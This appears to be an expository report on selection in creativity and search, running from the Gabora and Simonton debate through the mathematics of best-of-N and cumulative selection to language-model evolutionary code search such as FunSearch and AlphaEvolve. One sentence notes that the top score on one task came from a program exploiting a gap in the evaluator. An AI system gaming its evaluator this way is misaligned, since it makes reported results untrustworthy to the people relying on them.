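Selection, as Gabora understands it, compares the members of a generation by the same standard. A thinker has one idea after another, and each changes the standard for the next. Once Picasso had drawn the mother on the ladder, he saw the whole mural differently, so he judged the next sketch by different criteria. He also could not have made that sketch as he did without the earlier one. For both reasons, she says, the two sketches do not belong to one generation, and there is no consistent basis for selecting between them.

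Simonton replied that an artist does not have to discard one sketch before making another. Picasso's sketches accumulated, so he could later compare them all and choose. Gabora answered that returning to an old sketch is not the same as seeing it for the first time, because the artist's idea of it may have changed. She imagines a designer who gets stuck while designing a lounge chair, goes home and throws beanbags to his baby. The next day, he looks at the same design and realises that a big beanbag could fit the whole body, as a small one fits the hand.

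Gabora is right that a creator's standard changes, but this doesn't prevent selection. When an artist picks one of ten sketches, she judges them all by the standard she holds at that moment, however she came to hold it. Biological selection doesn't always have separate generations or a fixed standard either. In a flask of dividing bacteria, cells compete with their own descendants, and a type that becomes common can change the conditions for every other type. Gabora grants that selection criteria always change to some extent. Her objection is more serious for measuring progress. If Picasso's aims changed as he worked, we can't use a single scale to judge whether each sketch was better than the one before.

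Gabora also argues that ideas are inherited differently from biological traits. A child does not inherit its mother's tattoo, and in her view natural selection explains how adaptation can accumulate even though each generation loses what its parents acquired. But if a friend tells you an idea and you improve it before passing it on, the next person hears the improved version. Gabora argues that when acquired changes are passed on in this way, they overwhelm the slower effect of selection. She draws the same conclusion from expertise and remote associations, because if knowledge already directs people towards good ideas, that knowledge explains the improvement rather than selection.

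Selection and directed revision can both improve a creative work, and the share each contributes can vary. Suppose a composer writes ten versions of a phrase that would average 50 points by the standard she finally adopts. She picks a version worth 60 and revises it until it is worth 75. Selection contributed 10 of the 25 points gained and revision contributed 15, so revision did more, as Gabora would expect. The balance may be different for a composer who writes a hundred versions than for one who writes two. Gabora thinks creative people are closer to the second case, because human memory can bring together things that share features even if nobody has connected them before. People can therefore produce a few apt ideas without needing a large number of chance ones.

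Simonton responded to the point about inheritance by citing Darwin, whose later theory of pangenesis allowed for the inheritance of acquired characteristics. Gabora replied that Darwin knew such inheritance to be incompatible with natural selection. That is historically doubtful, because Darwin accepted in *On the Origin of Species* that some effects of use and disuse are inherited. Darwin's views settle little in any case, since even Lewontin's principles don't specify a mechanism of inheritance.

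Gabora's remaining point, that ideas have no clear lineages, is harder to answer. Biologists can trace which organisms descend from which, and a population has limits on who can breed with whom, whereas any idea can combine with any other. Thoughts about cars can lead to stop signs, toy trucks, paintings of stop signs and songs about toy trucks, and it isn't clear which of these are variants of which. Without lineages, there are no rates of reproduction to compare, so the mathematics of natural selection doesn't apply. Darwin's theory also doesn't predict backtracking, so if *Guernica* supports Campbell's theory, that support doesn't come from biology. Organisms have many mechanisms that prevent sudden large changes between generations, such as enzymes that correct errors in copied DNA.

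### What the loosened theory still predicts

Simonton now largely agrees that the theory does not need biology. In Simonton (2001), *Creativity as cognitive selection*, he was still asking how the theory might fit into a general account of selection that the philosopher David Hull and his colleagues had proposed. By 2022 he had placed it beside Darwin's theory in a wider family of selection processes. On this view, selection needs only blind variation and a way of keeping the good results, not genes or populations.

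Trial and selection can take many forms. A doctor may test three new treatments at the same time, while a physicist may run through one thought experiment after another. The searcher may know that an answer exists, as an archaeologist does when old documents record that an object is buried at a site. In other cases, the searcher may not know whether there is an answer. People can even select among ways of finding ideas. Someone who has tried several analogies without success may work backwards from the goal instead, or give up and let her mind wander.

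This flexibility protects the theory from Gabora's objections, but she asks what the theory offers without its link to Darwin, since psychologists already had other theories in which people first generate ideas and then explore them. Simonton answers that it predicts that creators will usually produce many more variants than they use, and that the quality of successive variants will rise and fall unpredictably. The theory therefore excludes a process in which each step corrects the error of the last, as when a computer calculates a square root by repeated approximation.

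Backtracking follows from the second prediction. If someone makes $N$ versions in an order unrelated to their quality, the last has only a $1/N$ chance of being the best. With ten versions, she will have to return to an earlier one nine times out of ten. This assumes that she did not use the results to decide when to stop. Someone who stops at the first satisfactory version will always find the best one last, even if the search was blind. So although backtracking can be evidence of a blind search, the lack of it does not show that the person had foresight.

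Simonton also says the theory would fail as an account of exceptional creativity if highly creative people generally got their best ideas at the first attempt. Showing this would require a large, representative sample of creative episodes with good records. A single case would not be enough, since anyone can make a lucky guess. The records also have to come from the time of the work. Samuel Taylor Coleridge claimed to have composed his poem "Kubla Khan" in an opium dream, but surviving evidence contradicts him. Elizabeth Bishop, by contrast, left more than a dozen heavily corrected drafts of her nineteen-line poem "One Art".

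Nobody seems to have assembled such a sample, and making it representative would be difficult because people who reject ideas in their heads leave no drafts for researchers to count. The physicist Michael Faraday wrote that even in the most successful cases, a scientist realises less than a tenth of his suggestions and hopes, and crushes many of them in silence. If he was right, archives greatly understate the number of failures.

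Simonton also predicts that blind variation should matter more in the arts than in the physical sciences, where experts agree more about what counts as a good answer. Artists should therefore be more open to experience and scientists more conscientious, and he reports that studies of personality have largely found this. The result is only weak support, because almost any theory would predict the same difference.

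Many failures are also weak evidence that a search is blind. Someone whose knowledge gives her a one-in-ten chance of success at each attempt will still fail about nine times for each success, so her drafts will contain many surplus variants. To measure how much her knowledge guides her, researchers have to compare her success rate with that of a search that uses no knowledge. Nobody can work out the rate for such a search in the case of a painting, because nobody can list the possible paintings.

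Simple artificial tasks make it possible to compare how people search with random search. In 2011 Kyle Jennings, Simonton and Stephen Palmer described a computer task that records, moment by moment, how people search for a pleasing visual composition. Other researchers have proposed using the shapes made by joining equal squares edge to edge. There are 12 such shapes with five squares and 4,655 with ten, so an experimenter can choose the size of the search and still list every candidate. Judges could mark the shapes that would make good icons, for example. The experimenter could then compare how often people find those shapes with how often a program finds them by moving squares at random.

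## How much improvement selection can extract from a number of trials

Even a search that uses no knowledge can improve a lot if it keeps its better results. The calculations below apply to bacteria, drafts of a melody and edits to a program, because they depend only on how the candidates vary, how many there are and what happens to the best ones.

### Selection changes the shares of what already exists

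Suppose a population contains several types. Let $x_i$ be the share of type $i$ and $w_i$ its fitness, here the average number of offspring. The replicator equation gives each type's share in the next generation:

$$x_i'=\frac{x_i\,w_i}{\bar w},\qquad \bar w=\sum_j x_j w_j .$$

A type gains share if its fitness is above the mean $\bar w$ and loses share if it is below. Suppose 1% of the bacteria in a flask are resistant to a drug and leave two offspring for every one that an ordinary cell leaves. The mean fitness is then 1.01, so the resistant share rises to 1.98% after one generation and about 91% after ten.

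Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, produces the same numbers. Suppose you think there is a 1% chance that a coin is two-headed. Heads is twice as likely with a two-headed coin as with a fair one. After one head, the probability that the coin is two-headed is 1.98%, and after ten heads in a row it is about 91%. *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic* (Harper, 2009) matches the two equations term by term. A type's share corresponds to the probability of a hypothesis before the evidence, its fitness to the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and its new share to the revised probability. *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (Shalizi, 2009) independently makes the same match and describes Bayesian updating as natural selection without variation.

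The replicator equation is more general than Bayes' rule because it lets a type's fitness depend on how common the other types are. In Bayes' rule, the chance that a fair coin lands heads does not depend on how probable you think the other hypotheses are. The equation they share is too weak to show that natural selection is itself a form of inference. *Universal Darwinism as a process of Bayesian inference* (John O. Campbell, 2016, not the psychologist Donald Campbell) draws that conclusion and extends it to mental models, culture and science. But as *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference* (Iacovacci, 2026) points out, the equation describes anything that grows in proportion to its size when we track only the shares. That includes things that do no inference, such as several savings accounts with different interest rates.

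The equation has a simpler form when growth is continuous. *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics*, as *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (2026) may be called for short, writes it as

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln x_i=f_i-\bar f,$$

where $f_i$ is the growth rate of type $i$ and $\bar f$ is the mean growth rate. The logarithm of the ratio between two types therefore changes at a rate equal to the difference between their growth rates. This is why the doubling times of Spiegelman's RNA molecules were enough to work out how quickly the resistant mutant would take over.

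Whichever form we use, a type with a share of zero stays at zero, so selection can only act on what variation supplies. Likewise, Bayes' rule cannot give any probability to a hypothesis that nobody has thought of.

Iacovacci separates the two contributions. If each type's fitness stays constant, the mean fitness changes from one generation to the next by

$$\Delta\bar w=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(w)}{\bar w}+\frac{\mathrm{E}[w\,\tau]}{\bar w}.$$

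The first term is the effect of selection, which depends on the variance of fitness in the population. The second is the effect of mutation, where $\tau$ is the average change in fitness that mutation causes between a parent of a given type and its offspring. Suppose half the population has a fitness of 1 and the other half 2. The mean is 1.5 and the variance is 0.25, so selection raises the mean by about 0.17 in the first generation. As the fitter type takes over, the variance shrinks and so do the gains. Without mutation, the mean cannot exceed 2.

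If mutation lowers the fitness of offspring by 0.1 on average, it cancels more than half of the first gain. But the same mutations may include a rare one that produces a fitness of 3, and only such a mutation can take the population beyond its old limit.

### The best of many independent trials

The simplest way to use selection is best-of-N, which means drawing $N$ candidates independently and keeping the one with the highest score. Suppose the quality of the candidates follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The expected quality of the best one, measured in standard deviations above the mean, is

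$$E_N=N\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}x\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{N-1}\,dx .$$

Here $\varphi(x)$ is the height of the bell curve at $x$ and $\Phi(x)$ is the share of draws below $x$. The formula adds up the cases in which one draw lands at $x$ and the other $N-1$ land below it. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (Cook, 2022) gives a more general form that also covers lower-ranked draws, such as the second and third best. The integral has to be evaluated by computer, but *Accurate Approximation to the Extreme Order Statistics of Gaussian Samples* (Chen and Tyler, 1999) shows that $\Phi^{-1}(0.5264^{1/N})$ approximates it very closely.

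The expected best of 10 draws from a normal distribution is about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, rising to about 2.5 for 100 draws, 3.2 for 1,000 and 4.9 for 1,000,000. If a composer's drafts average 50 points with a standard deviation of 10, her expected best score is about 65 after ten drafts, 75 after a hundred, 82 after a thousand and 99 after a million.

Returns fall this steeply because very good candidates are much rarer than good ones. The height of the bell curve at $x$ standard deviations above the mean is proportional to $e^{-x^2/2}$, so each further standard deviation thins out the candidates by a larger factor than the last. One draw in 44 is more than two standard deviations above the mean, and one in 741 is more than three. Going from two to three takes about 17 times as many draws, from three to four another 43 times as many, and from four to five another 110 times.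 The writer Gwern gives a simple upper bound for the expected best of $N$ draws, $\sqrt{2\ln N}$, which grows only as the square root of the logarithm of the number of draws.

These figures assume that the evaluator measures quality perfectly. If the score and the true quality are both normally distributed and have correlation $r$, the candidate with the best score has an expected quality of only $rE_N$. With a correlation of 0.5, the best-scoring candidate of 1,000 is on average about 1.6 standard deviations above the mean in true quality. A perfect evaluator would achieve nearly as much with ten candidates, so improving the evaluator can help more than drawing more candidates.

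### Selection in rounds

Cumulative selection divides the same trials into rounds, and each round starts from what the last one kept. The biologist Richard Dawkins illustrated the effect in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986) with a line from *Hamlet*, "METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL". The phrase has 28 characters, each one of 26 letters or a space, so there are $27^{28}$ possible strings of this length, or about $10^{40}$. A computer that guessed a trillion strings a second would need, on average, nearly thirty billion times the age of the universe to produce the phrase.

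Dawkins wrote a program that began with a random string and copied it many times with occasional errors. The program picked the copy that most resembled a target phrase and repeated the process with that copy. Three runs reached the target after 43, 64 and 41 rounds.

We can calculate the minimum number of rounds by counting bits of information, each of which halves the number of possibilities. Each character has 27 possibilities, or $\log_2 27\approx4.75$ bits, so the whole phrase contains about 133 bits. Picking one of 100 copies in each round supplies at most $\log_2 100\approx6.6$ bits. Twenty rounds supply slightly too few bits, so the program needs at least 21.

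To see why this limit holds, suppose all the random copying errors are fixed in advance. The target phrase then affects only which of the 100 copies the program picks in each round. Twenty rounds of picking can lead to at most $100^{20}=10^{40}$ different final strings, but there are about $1.2\times10^{40}$ possible phrases, so some phrases would be out of reach.

Actual runs take longer because the copies are not spread so evenly over the possibilities. Suppose each character has a 5% chance of being replaced by a random one. When only one character is still wrong, it must change to the right one while the other 27 stay intact, which happens in about one copy in 2,000. With 100 copies a round, this last correction takes about 21 rounds on average. The whole phrase takes about 80 rounds, or roughly 8,000 strings, which is still tiny compared with $10^{40}$.

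Dawkins's example simplifies a great deal, most importantly by fixing the target in advance. The evaluator already contains the phrase, so the program only transfers 133 bits from the evaluator to the string. Dawkins warned that this is misleading, because evolution has no distant goal. Similarly, a composer may recognise a good ending when she hears it, but she has no copy of it to compare with her drafts.

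The program also gives credit for every correct character. If it rewarded only the complete phrase, selection could not favor one copy over another until one happened to match, and the search would be no better than guessing. In addition, any incorrect string can be improved by changing a single character. Many real problems are different. A half-finished change to a piece of software, for example, may stop it from running.

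The table gives the expected total gain, in standard deviations, for a simple model of a search that works in rounds and has 1,000 trials in total. In each round, the search draws new candidates and keeps the parent if none of them is better. The candidates' quality has a standard deviation of 1. On average, candidates are as good as their parent in the first column of results and two standard deviations worse in the second.

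| Use of 1,000 trials | As good as the parent on average | Two standard deviations worse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 round of 1,000 | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| 10 rounds of 100 | 25 | 5.2 |
| 100 rounds of 10 | 154 | 8.0 |
| 1,000 rounds of 1 | 399 | 8.5 |

Working in rounds is better in both columns, because later candidates build on each improvement immediately. But the advantage is much smaller in the second column, which is probably closer to most real searches, where changes usually make things worse. Using 100 rounds of 10 gives almost all of that advantage, and takes a tenth as long as 1,000 single trials if the ten tests in a round can run side by side.

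The large numbers in the first column also reflect the model's optimistic assumption that improving the hundredth version is as easy as improving the first. In practice, a lineage can run out of easy improvements or get stuck, so only experiments can show when many short runs do better than a few long ones.

### How many bits a generation can gain

Dawkins's program picks a single parent in each round, whereas a biological population has many parents, and in sexual species their genes mix. Several writers have tried to derive a limit on the speed of evolution from the amount of selection. For example, if two parents have sixteen children and two survive, selection picks one child in eight, which seems to allow at most $\log_2 8=3$ bits per generation. Yudkowsky discussed this argument in *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* and defended a limit of one bit per generation.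 He later added that a simulation of a sexual population had not matched his result.

In 1999, the physicist David MacKay explained how sex could let selection improve a population much faster. In his model, a genome is a string of $G$ positions, each with a good or a bad version, and fitness is the number of good ones. Every generation produces twice as many children as there are parents, and the fitter half survives. When variation comes only from mutation, the population gains up to roughly one bit per generation. With recombination, in which each child gets a random mixture of its parents' genomes, the gain can be on the order of $\sqrt G$ bits per generation.

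Suppose the genome has $G = 10,000$ positions and half of them have the good version at the start. The number of good versions in a randomly mixed genome then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{G}/2$, or 50. Keeping the fitter half of the children raises the average by about 0.8 of a standard deviation, or 40 good versions. The gain per generation then shrinks somewhat, because selection reduces the variation and recombination restores only part of it. In MacKay's model, a sexual population would have the good version at every position after about 250 generations. It would gain 10,000 bits in that time, an average of 40 per generation, whereas at one bit per generation it would take 10,000 generations.

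This is consistent with the limit on Dawkins's program, because selecting half of a large population involves a separate decision about each child, and together those decisions can supply far more than one bit. Without recombination, most of that information is lost, because two good mutations in different individuals compete and one usually disappears. Recombination lets a descendant inherit both.

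MacKay's model also helps explain the failed simulation. If each position mutates with probability $m$ per generation, mutation damages up to about $mG$ good versions, while selection can restore about $\sqrt G$. The two balance when $G$ is about $1/m^2$. *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* reports that when Wei Dai rewrote the simulation, the amount of genetic information selection could maintain also grew with the inverse square of the mutation rate.

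The result depends on strong assumptions. Selection has to rank the children exactly, the population has to be large enough not to lose good versions by chance, and every position has to recombine freely with every other. The most doubtful assumption is that each good version adds the same amount to fitness whichever other versions the genome contains. Where genes work only in certain combinations, mixing two successful genomes can break up the combinations that made them successful. Otto and Lenormand (2002) report that, in theoretical models, high rates of sex and recombination evolve only under quite restrictive conditions, although many of these models assume infinite, unstructured populations. The $\sqrt G$ figure is therefore best read as what recombination could achieve in a very favourable case, not as an estimate for any real species.

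Whether improvements work independently also matters when people or programs combine them. A coding agent can benefit from both a faster search tool and a better way of editing files if the two don't interfere with each other. If they are built for different file formats, combining them may produce a worse agent than either change alone.

### What a better proposer saves

Improving the proposer can save far more trials than changing how the search uses them. If each candidate independently has a one in $k$ chance of being an improvement, finding one takes $k$ tests on average, so raising the rate from one in a million to one in a hundred reduces the number of tests by a factor of 10,000. A 95% chance of finding an improvement requires about $3k$ tests, so the reduction is the same.

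The coding agent that Robeyns and colleagues built cost about 470 dollars a round. At that price, each improvement would cost an average of nearly half a billion dollars if one proposal in a million succeeded, and about 47,000 dollars if one in a hundred did. Blind variation is practical for bacteria, whose trials use almost no resources, but not for a program whose every test takes hours.

Biological evolution also loses many improvements. In 1927 the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane calculated that a new mutation with a small advantage $s$ has only about a $2s$ chance of spreading through a large population, because its first few carriers may happen to leave no offspring. A mutation that raises fitness by 1% disappears about 49 times out of 50. If such a mutation occurs once in a million births, a population needs about 50 million births on average before one spreads. A program that stores its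 best version doesn't lose improvements this way, though it may store the wrong version if the scores are noisy.

A better proposer can match the same result with far fewer trials. The expected best of 1,000,000 normal draws is about 1.6 standard deviations higher than the best of 1,000, so a composer whose average draft improves by that much will do as well with 1,000 drafts as she used to with a million. She could also benefit from making her drafts more varied, because doubling the standard deviation doubles the gain from selection. The best of ten such drafts is about 3.1 of the old standard deviations above the mean, nearly as good as the best of a thousand ordinary ones. A proposer that produces only safe, similar candidates gains less from selection, even if its average candidate is good.

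Both kinds of proposer succeed less often once a search has found the easy improvements. As $k$ rises, a proposer that once succeeded once in 100 trials may succeed only once in 10,000. The saving by a factor of 10,000 applies to one stage of a search and may be larger or smaller at the next.

### Ideas as draws from a distribution

Economists have applied the same mathematics to research. In *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, Kortum (1997) wanted to explain why patenting and productivity growth in the United States stayed roughly constant over four decades while research employment grew sixfold. In his model, researchers draw new production techniques from a probability distribution. A draw matters only if it improves on the technological frontier, Kortum's term for the best techniques found so far.

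In the simplest case, all the draws come independently from one distribution, so the $n$th draw has a $1/n$ chance of being the best so far, as with drafts made in an order unrelated to their quality. Going from 100 draws to 200 produces about 0.7 new records on average, and so does going from a million to two million. The total number of draws must therefore grow exponentially for new records to keep coming at a constant rate, which fits the American figures.

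Kortum also lets earlier research improve the distribution from which later researchers draw, which in this report's terms means that the proposer gets better. But he notes that this effect cannot have been too strong, or patents per researcher would not have fallen.

How much each new record adds depends on the tail of the distribution, which contains the rare, very good ideas. In a Pareto distribution, which has a fat tail, the share of draws above $x$ falls as a power of $x$, say $x^{-2}$. The following table compares it with two thin-tailed distributions. Each entry is the level that one draw in $N$ exceeds, which is close to the typical best of $N$ draws.

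| Distribution | $N=100$ | $N=10{,}000$ | $N=1{,}000{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto, with tail $x^{-2}$ | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Exponential, with mean 1 | 4.6 | 9.2 | 13.8 |
| Normal, in standard deviations | 2.3 | 3.7 | 4.8 |

With the Pareto distribution, every hundredfold increase in draws makes the best idea ten times better, so productivity grows exponentially if the number of draws does. With the exponential distribution, each hundredfold increase adds only 4.6 to the best idea, so productivity keeps rising but its growth rate falls towards zero. With the normal distribution, each hundredfold increase adds less than the one before. Kortum's model can therefore explain steady growth only if the distribution of ideas meets a special condition, as the Pareto distribution does.

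Jones (2023), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, showed that fat tails are unnecessary if the number of draws grows fast enough. New ideas often combine old ones, and the number of possible combinations grows very quickly. If a recipe can include or leave out each of $n$ ingredients, there are $2^n$ possible recipes. Jones repeats earlier economists' comparison that a child's chemistry set allows more combinations than there are atoms in the universe. At the usual estimate of $10^{80}$ atoms, 266 ingredients are enough to exceed that number.

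A set of $n$ ingredients can be combined into $2^n$ recipes. If the distribution of recipe quality has a thin tail, the quality of the best recipe depends on the logarithm of the number of recipes, which is proportional to $n$. Suppose the number of ingredients doubles every ten years. If quality follows an exponential distribution, the best recipe also becomes twice as good every ten years. If it follows a normal distribution, the quality of the best recipe grows with the square root of $n$ and takes twenty years to double. Growth is exponential in both cases, although neither distribution has a fat tail.

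The calculation treats each recipe as an independent draw, which overstates the expected improvement because two recipes that share 299 of 300 ingredients will often be about equally good. The model also assumes that the number of recipes people evaluate grows as fast as the number of possible recipes. If recipe quality is normally distributed, a laboratory that can test only a million randomly chosen recipes can expect the best to be about 4.9 standard deviations above the mean, whether it has 100 ingredients or 400. Songyuan Teng, an economist at Yale, considers the empirical evidence on growth through combination thin.

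## Search in which a language model proposes the variants

Since 2023, researchers have built searches in which a language model writes the candidates, usually as computer programs. An evaluator runs and scores each program, and the good ones are given back to the model to use in its next attempt. Because the model has learned from a great deal of human code, it should propose much better candidates than random mutation would. This makes it hard to tell how much of the success comes from the model and how much from the evolutionary rules for keeping earlier programs and choosing which to build on.

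### The loop in FunSearch

Google DeepMind's FunSearch was an early system of this kind. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) applied it to the cap set problem. A cap set is a set of points, no three in a line, in an $n$-dimensional grid with three positions along each dimension. The problem is to find the largest such set. For $n=8$ there are roughly $3^{1600}$ possibilities, far too many to check.

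The researchers wrote a program skeleton that starts with an empty set and keeps adding the permitted point with the highest priority. The model had to write only the function that assigns the priorities. A round works as follows:

1. The system picks two functions from an archive, favouring high scores and short code. At the start, the archive contains only a trivial function that gives every point the same priority.
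2. It puts both into a prompt, the lower-scoring one first, followed by the heading of a third function with nothing under it.
3. The model writes the third function.
4. The evaluator runs this function inside the skeleton and counts the points in the resulting cap set.
5. The system discards functions that crash, take too long or give an invalid set. It adds the rest to the archive with their scores.

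To keep the candidates varied, the system divides the archive into separate groups, called islands. Every four hours, it empties the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest and restarts each with a top program from a surviving island.

FunSearch used about a million samples from the model. It found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, larger than any known before, but only 4 of 140 runs found one that large. It also improved a rule for packing items into bins as they arrive. On the largest simulated test, a standard rule exceeded a theoretical minimum number of bins by 3.79%, and the new rule exceeded it by 0.03%.

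### AlphaEvolve

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes FunSearch's successor, which applies the same loop to larger programs. FunSearch changed one function of ten to twenty lines, whereas AlphaEvolve can edit whole files with hundreds of lines. Its tests can run for hours on many machines, and it needs thousands of samples, compared with millions for FunSearch.

In each round, the system picks a parent program and several others as inspiration. The prompt contains their code and scores, and any background the user supplies. The model returns replacements for particular passages of the parent's code. The system applies them, tests the result and stores it. Novikov and colleagues used a fast model to produce many ideas and a slower, stronger model to produce occasional better ones. To save time, the evaluator can begin with easy tests and drop programs that fail them.

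AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two $4\times4$ matrices. The school method takes 64 multiplications of numbers. Volker Strassen's 1969 method, applied to $2\times2$ blocks and then again within them, takes $7^2=49$. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 and works for complex numbers. Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on over 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known construction on about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%. Some improvements were tiny, such as lowering a bound from 0.380927 to 0.380924.

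Google also used AlphaEvolve on its own computing systems. Novikov and colleagues report a more efficient way to schedule work in data centres, a simpler circuit for AI chips and faster training of the language model that AlphaEvolve uses. The faster training comes closest to self-improvement, but it doesn't necessarily make the model better at proposing programs.

Tests that removed parts of AlphaEvolve suggest that the evolutionary loop, the background in the prompt, editing whole files and using strong models all contributed to the results. Novikov and colleagues add that the system did better as the underlying model improved. However, AlphaEvolve was designed around these parts, so removing one does not show how well a simpler system designed without it would do.

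### Guided edits and unknown results

Programs that wrote other programs by trial and selection existed long before language models. They typically changed code at random, and their designers had to choose which changes to allow for each kind of problem. Romera-Paredes and colleagues argue that a language model makes better suggestions because it has learned common patterns from human code and can use information in the prompt.

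Novikov and colleagues illustrate this with a program that classifies images. The prompt contains the code and its accuracy, 86.2%. The model's reply describes the network as small, adds layers and switches to a training method that it calls generally better. Sober defines a change as directed if it is more probable because it is fitter. The edit broadly fits this definition, since the model learned to suggest the method from people who used it because it worked. The guidance comes from success on earlier tasks, much as Campbell's vicarious selectors store the results of earlier trials. Bacterial mutations have no such connection with what has worked before.

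The edits are still blind in the weaker sense that the model doesn't know whether they will raise the score. Romera-Paredes and colleagues doubt that the model in FunSearch made much use of the problem's context. They describe the model as a source of varied, syntactically correct programs "with occasionally interesting ideas". Most of the model's advantage over random mutation may therefore have come from avoiding broken programs.

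In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded 121 runs of four systems on 16 tasks, with 100 steps in each run, and had a language model sort the edits to the programs into nine types. The most common type was adjusting numerical settings, but changes to a program's structure or efficiency were more likely to raise its score.

About 30% of the lines models added were exact copies of lines the same search had deleted. Some of these reversals may have been useful, since a line that harms one version can help another. But they also suggest that the models often repeated themselves, perhaps because each prompt contains only a small part of the search's history.

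The best program descended from the starting program in a median of six steps in mathematics and four in competitive programming. Most of the 100 steps in a run therefore produced programs that were not ancestors of the best one, though some may have influenced it as examples in a prompt. Although the model's edits are guided, the search still needs trial and selection.

### Two simple baselines

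If the model proposes such good variants, simply asking it many times might work as well as an evolutionary search. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, tested this on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. AlphaEvolve's code is not public, so they compared two simple methods with ShinkaEvolve, a similar open-source system. Each method had a budget of $20 per problem for models from the same family, enough for 500 to 800 rounds of ShinkaEvolve.

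Their first method, independent sampling, is best-of-N applied to programs. In the second, the model writes twenty programs, then twenty more after seeing three of the earlier ones with their results. The process starts afresh after ten generations. The method picks the three examples at random from the programs that ran successfully, so a program's score does not affect its chance of becoming an example.

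Independent sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on two of the nine problems, tied on two and lost on five. The other simple method, the sequential one, beat it on four, tied on two and lost on three. These counts are uncertain because the researchers could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem.

The budget may also have been too small for some problems. The kissing number is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central one without overlapping. In eleven dimensions, AlphaEvolve raised the record from 592 to 593, but the three methods in this comparison found only 402 to 438. Their scores on this problem are therefore weak evidence of which would do best in a longer search. Gideoni and colleagues expect their conclusion to hold for larger budgets, and cite later work on formal proofs in which a very simple system competed well with AlphaEvolve at hundreds of dollars per experiment.

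Independent sampling did worse in ten machine learning competitions. Programs there almost never ran at the first attempt, so both simple methods needed an extra step in which the model repaired its code. With that step, independent sampling matched or beat AIDE, a system built for such competitions, in only two competitions, while the sequential method did so in six. Showing the model earlier results seems to help more on such tasks, even without an elaborate way of choosing them.

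Different prompts can also make one search look better than another. ShinkaEvolve found its best known packing of 26 circles in a square in all three runs with its usual prompt, which contains expert advice, but in one of three runs with a prompt containing little advice. Six runs are too few to measure the size of the effect, but researchers who compare methods with different prompts may credit the search with an improvement that came from the prompt.

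### A better statement of the problem

The most striking result in the study came from changing a problem about the uncertainty inequality. This inequality concerns a function and its Fourier transform, which describes the function as a mixture of waves. Each of the two has a distance from zero beyond which it is never negative, and the product of these distances cannot be smaller than some unknown constant. Any suitable function gives an upper bound on this constant, and mathematicians want the lowest bound they can find.

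The previous record for the bound, 0.3523, came from functions with four terms. AlphaEvolve searched among functions of the same form and reached 0.3521, as did ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods. Gideoni and colleagues then allowed eight terms and rescaled them to avoid numerical errors. With the same budget, all three methods they tested reached 0.3482. Reformulating the problem this way lowered the bound by 0.0039, about twenty times the improvement from searching among four-term functions.

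Allowing more terms cannot make the best possible bound worse, because the extra terms can always be zero. If $A$ is the old search space, $B$ the larger one and $f(x)$ the bound that candidate $x$ gives, then

$$\min_{x\in B} f(x)\;\le\;\min_{x\in A} f(x)\qquad\text{whenever }A\subseteq B.$$

A larger space can also be harder to search, so the inequality does not guarantee that a search will find the better solutions. Within each space, very different methods reached the same value. They had probably come close to the best that each space contained, so a better search of the old space could have gained very little.

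### Rankings that change with the budget

Comparing search strategies at only one budget of runs and steps can mislead, even when the prompts and models are the same. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) compared three evolutionary strategies, OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve, on five tasks. They ran each strategy 40 times on each task, with 200 steps per run. From these runs, they calculated the expected best score for any smaller number of runs and steps.

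The ranking of EvoX, AdaEvolve and OpenEvolve depended on how many runs the researchers counted. On a task about sending data cheaply between data centres, AdaEvolve ranked first, OpenEvolve second and EvoX last after one run. When the researchers took the best of forty runs, EvoX ranked first, AdaEvolve second and OpenEvolve last. On the Heilbronn problem, which is to place points so that no three form a very small triangle, AdaEvolve led after one run and EvoX led after forty.

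Rankings can reverse like this when one strategy has the better average and another has more variable results. Suppose both strategies' scores are normally distributed, the first with a mean of 55 and a standard deviation of 5, and the second with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. On a single run, the first strategy leads by five points on average. The second strategy's expected best score is slightly higher after four runs, and after forty it leads by about 72 to 66, because the expected best of forty normal draws is about 2.16 standard deviations above the mean.

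The best way to divide steps into runs also varied. With about 800 steps in total on a task about scheduling work for language models, EvoX did best with 4 runs of 196 steps and OpenEvolve with 36 runs of 22. Giving both the same number of steps per run would put at least one of them at a disadvantage.

The rankings at forty runs are not final either. Only forty runs were available, so the best of forty is a single observed result, and another forty might produce a different order. On one task, the highest score came from a program that exploited a gap in the evaluator. Oved and colleagues' results cast doubt on conclusions drawn from one run per method, including some of those in the comparison with ShinkaEvolve, but they do not show that evolution adds nothing.

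### Evidence that earlier results help

*Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (Beck, Ogren and Kobren, 2026) reports a clearer benefit from selection, though its method is also very simple. The search stores only the best program so far. In each round, the model proposes many edits to that program, and the best edited version replaces it if it scores at least as well. This is cumulative selection without an archive, islands or recombination.

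They compared Hill Sampling with repeated edits of the original program, using three runs per method and the same number of samples for each. On circle packing, only versions of Hill Sampling reached the top scores. Hill Sampling also did best on a problem of Paul Erdős about how little a function and its complement can overlap, although repeated edits of the original had a good average. On a third problem, about sets of whole numbers with many more differences than sums, there was no clear difference between the methods.

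Beck and colleagues then added other features of evolutionary systems to the search for the overlap problem, including several top programs, deliberately different programs and separate subpopulations. None gave a significant advantage. Their results therefore support building on the best program, but not these additions. Their record for circle packing is less informative, because it beat the best published result only in the ninth significant digit.

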